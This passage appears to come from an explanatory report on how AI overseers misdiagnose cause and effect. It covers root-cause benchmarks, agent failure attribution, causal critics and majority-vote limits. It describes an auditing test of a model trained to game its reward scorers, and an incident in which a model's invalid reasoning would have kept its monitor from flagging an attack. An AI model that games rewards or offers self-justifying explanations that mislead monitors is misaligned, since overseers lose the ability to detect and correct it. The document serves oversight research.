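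The OpenRCA benchmark, published in 2025, covers 335 failures in large software systems. The model has to work out from logs and measurements which component failed, when and why. It can mistake a symptom for the source, because when a database fails, every service that relies on it slows down, and the slow services may set off most of the alarms. In the original tests, the best result came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 11.34% of the failures with an agent built for the task. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim and colleagues ran the benchmark with five models in 2026 and examined what went wrong. The most common faults, misreading the data and leaving parts of the system unexplored, occurred in all five models, and better prompts alone did not fix them.

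A team of AI agents can fail in a similar way, when an early mistake causes later ones that are easier to see. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, a 2025 paper by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, defines the decisive mistake as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Finding that step means answering a counterfactual question, which is on Pearl's third level. The best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. A method that picks a later step may have mistaken a consequence for its cause or misread the transcript, and the scores do not show which.

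In the closest test to real oversight, Anthropic had AI agents audit a deliberately misaligned model in 2025. The model had learned to do whatever it believed the programs that score answers in training would reward, including adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. An auditor that reported only the chocolate would have found a symptom, and training the model to leave chocolate out would not have stopped it from doing whatever else it believed would score well. A single AI auditor found the underlying cause in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled many investigations found it in 42%. Current models are several generations ahead of those auditors and would probably do better.

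No published study appears to have measured how often AI overseers reverse cause and effect when they diagnose another model's misbehaviour. The failure scores above do not separate reversals from other mistakes.

The earlier results on academic papers, bare variable names and ACED's simulated repairs give only a rough idea of what to expect. A transcript of a misbehaving model differs from all of these because it contains the model's own account of why it acted, which the Mythos 5 incident suggests can be misleading.

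### Critics that read a model's reasoning

A helper can criticise another model's causal reasoning before anyone acts on it. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) proposes a critic that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for three weaknesses: a possible confounder the model never considered, a correlation it treated as the effect of an intervention, and a back-door path it failed to check. The critic doesn't need to know the right answer or the true causal graph.

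Their argument for criticising reasons starts from a flaw in ordinary training. A model that mistakes a correlation for a cause will still get some answers right, and a reward for right answers then strengthens the mistaken reasoning. One of their theorems applies this to hidden confounders: a reward that depends only on the observed X and Y can't rule out a false arrow from X to Y. (An agent that sets X at random could rule it out, though.)

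To test the critic, Chang and Geng used the 1,360 tempting but unsupported claims from CausalT5K described in the last section. When a model accepted one, they either told it only that its answer was wrong or gave it a causal critique.

| Model | Claims wrongly accepted | Corrected when told only the outcome | Corrected after causal critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% | 91.4% | 93.5% |
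| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 24.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9% | 100% | 83.3% |

The critique made a large difference for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, which otherwise mostly kept their wrong answers. It made little difference for the three models that already changed about 90% of their answers when told they were wrong. Claude's figures come from only 12 cases, so its apparent decline is weak evidence.

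These rates overstate what the critic would achieve in practice, because it gave feedback only on answers that the answer key marked wrong. A real overseer has no answer key and would have to criticise right answers too. GPT-5.2 was wrong in about 50 of the 1,360 cases, and the critique corrected about 38 of them. If criticism made the model abandon just 3% of its roughly 1,310 right answers, the gain would disappear. In the last section's test of user pressure, which used different cases, GPT-5.2 abandoned 12.7% of its right answers after the user expressed doubt. A specific causal criticism may do less damage than vague doubt, since the critic has less to object to in a sound answer. But Chang and Geng also found that criticism delivered with authority made GPT-3.5 and Gemini worse on balance, and they suggest sending such cases to another model or to a person.

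The figures also combine all kinds of causal error, so they do not show how often the critic corrects a reversed causal direction. The collection could be used to measure this, because Geng and colleagues label each invalid claim in its simplest tier with one of ten traps, including confounding, survivorship bias, reverse causation and mistaking sequence for causation. They also include eight kinds of valid design, such as randomised trials and lotteries. The full collection has 5,147 cases in ten subject areas, one of which is AI and technology.

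Regression to the mean, another trap on the list, is why the manager's worst teams would tend to improve anyway. A helper that compares an agent's worst week with the week after a fix can wrongly credit the fix for the improvement.

A helper could note that repeated commands may be a result of failure and still wrongly recommend limiting them, like the models in the last section that recognised a flaw but ignored it in their answers.

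### When the critic and the model share a mistake

A critic trained on much the same text as the model it checks may make the same causal errors. If both treat repeated commands as a cause of failure, the critic will find nothing wrong with an argument for limiting repeated commands. It can check whether the model's reasoning covers the possibility that hard tasks cause both the repeated commands and the failures, but it cannot tell from the reasoning alone whether they do.

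Asking the model several times does not solve this. One common method takes many answers from the same model and keeps the most frequent. Chang and Geng found that this method and two similar ones worked less well on GPT-4 Turbo's wrong answers than telling the model it was wrong. They attribute this to separate lines of reasoning arriving at the same shortcut, which a majority vote then confirms.

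Like the consistency check that Chang tested on CausalT3, RAudit, a 2026 protocol by the same authors for auditing reasoning, hides the correct answer from the auditor and can pass a consistent argument that starts from a false premise. Weaker judges also missed cases where a model gave in to the user that stronger judges caught, so an audit that finds no problems may reflect a weak auditor rather than sound reasoning.

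A monitor can also adopt a mistake made by the model it is watching. In an analysis cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour in an earlier incident with Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. The monitor would have treated the model's explanation as evidence about the situation, but the same drive that led to the attack may have produced that explanation.

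Testing the correction provides evidence that neither the model nor the critic supplied, and it is easier with AI systems than with people. The manager in the last section could not rerun a team's last two months with fewer meetings, but an engineer can start an agent many times from the same point and change only one thing. For the coding agent, the engineer would limit repeats in a randomly chosen half of the runs and count finished tasks in both halves, since counting repeats would only confirm that the limit was on.
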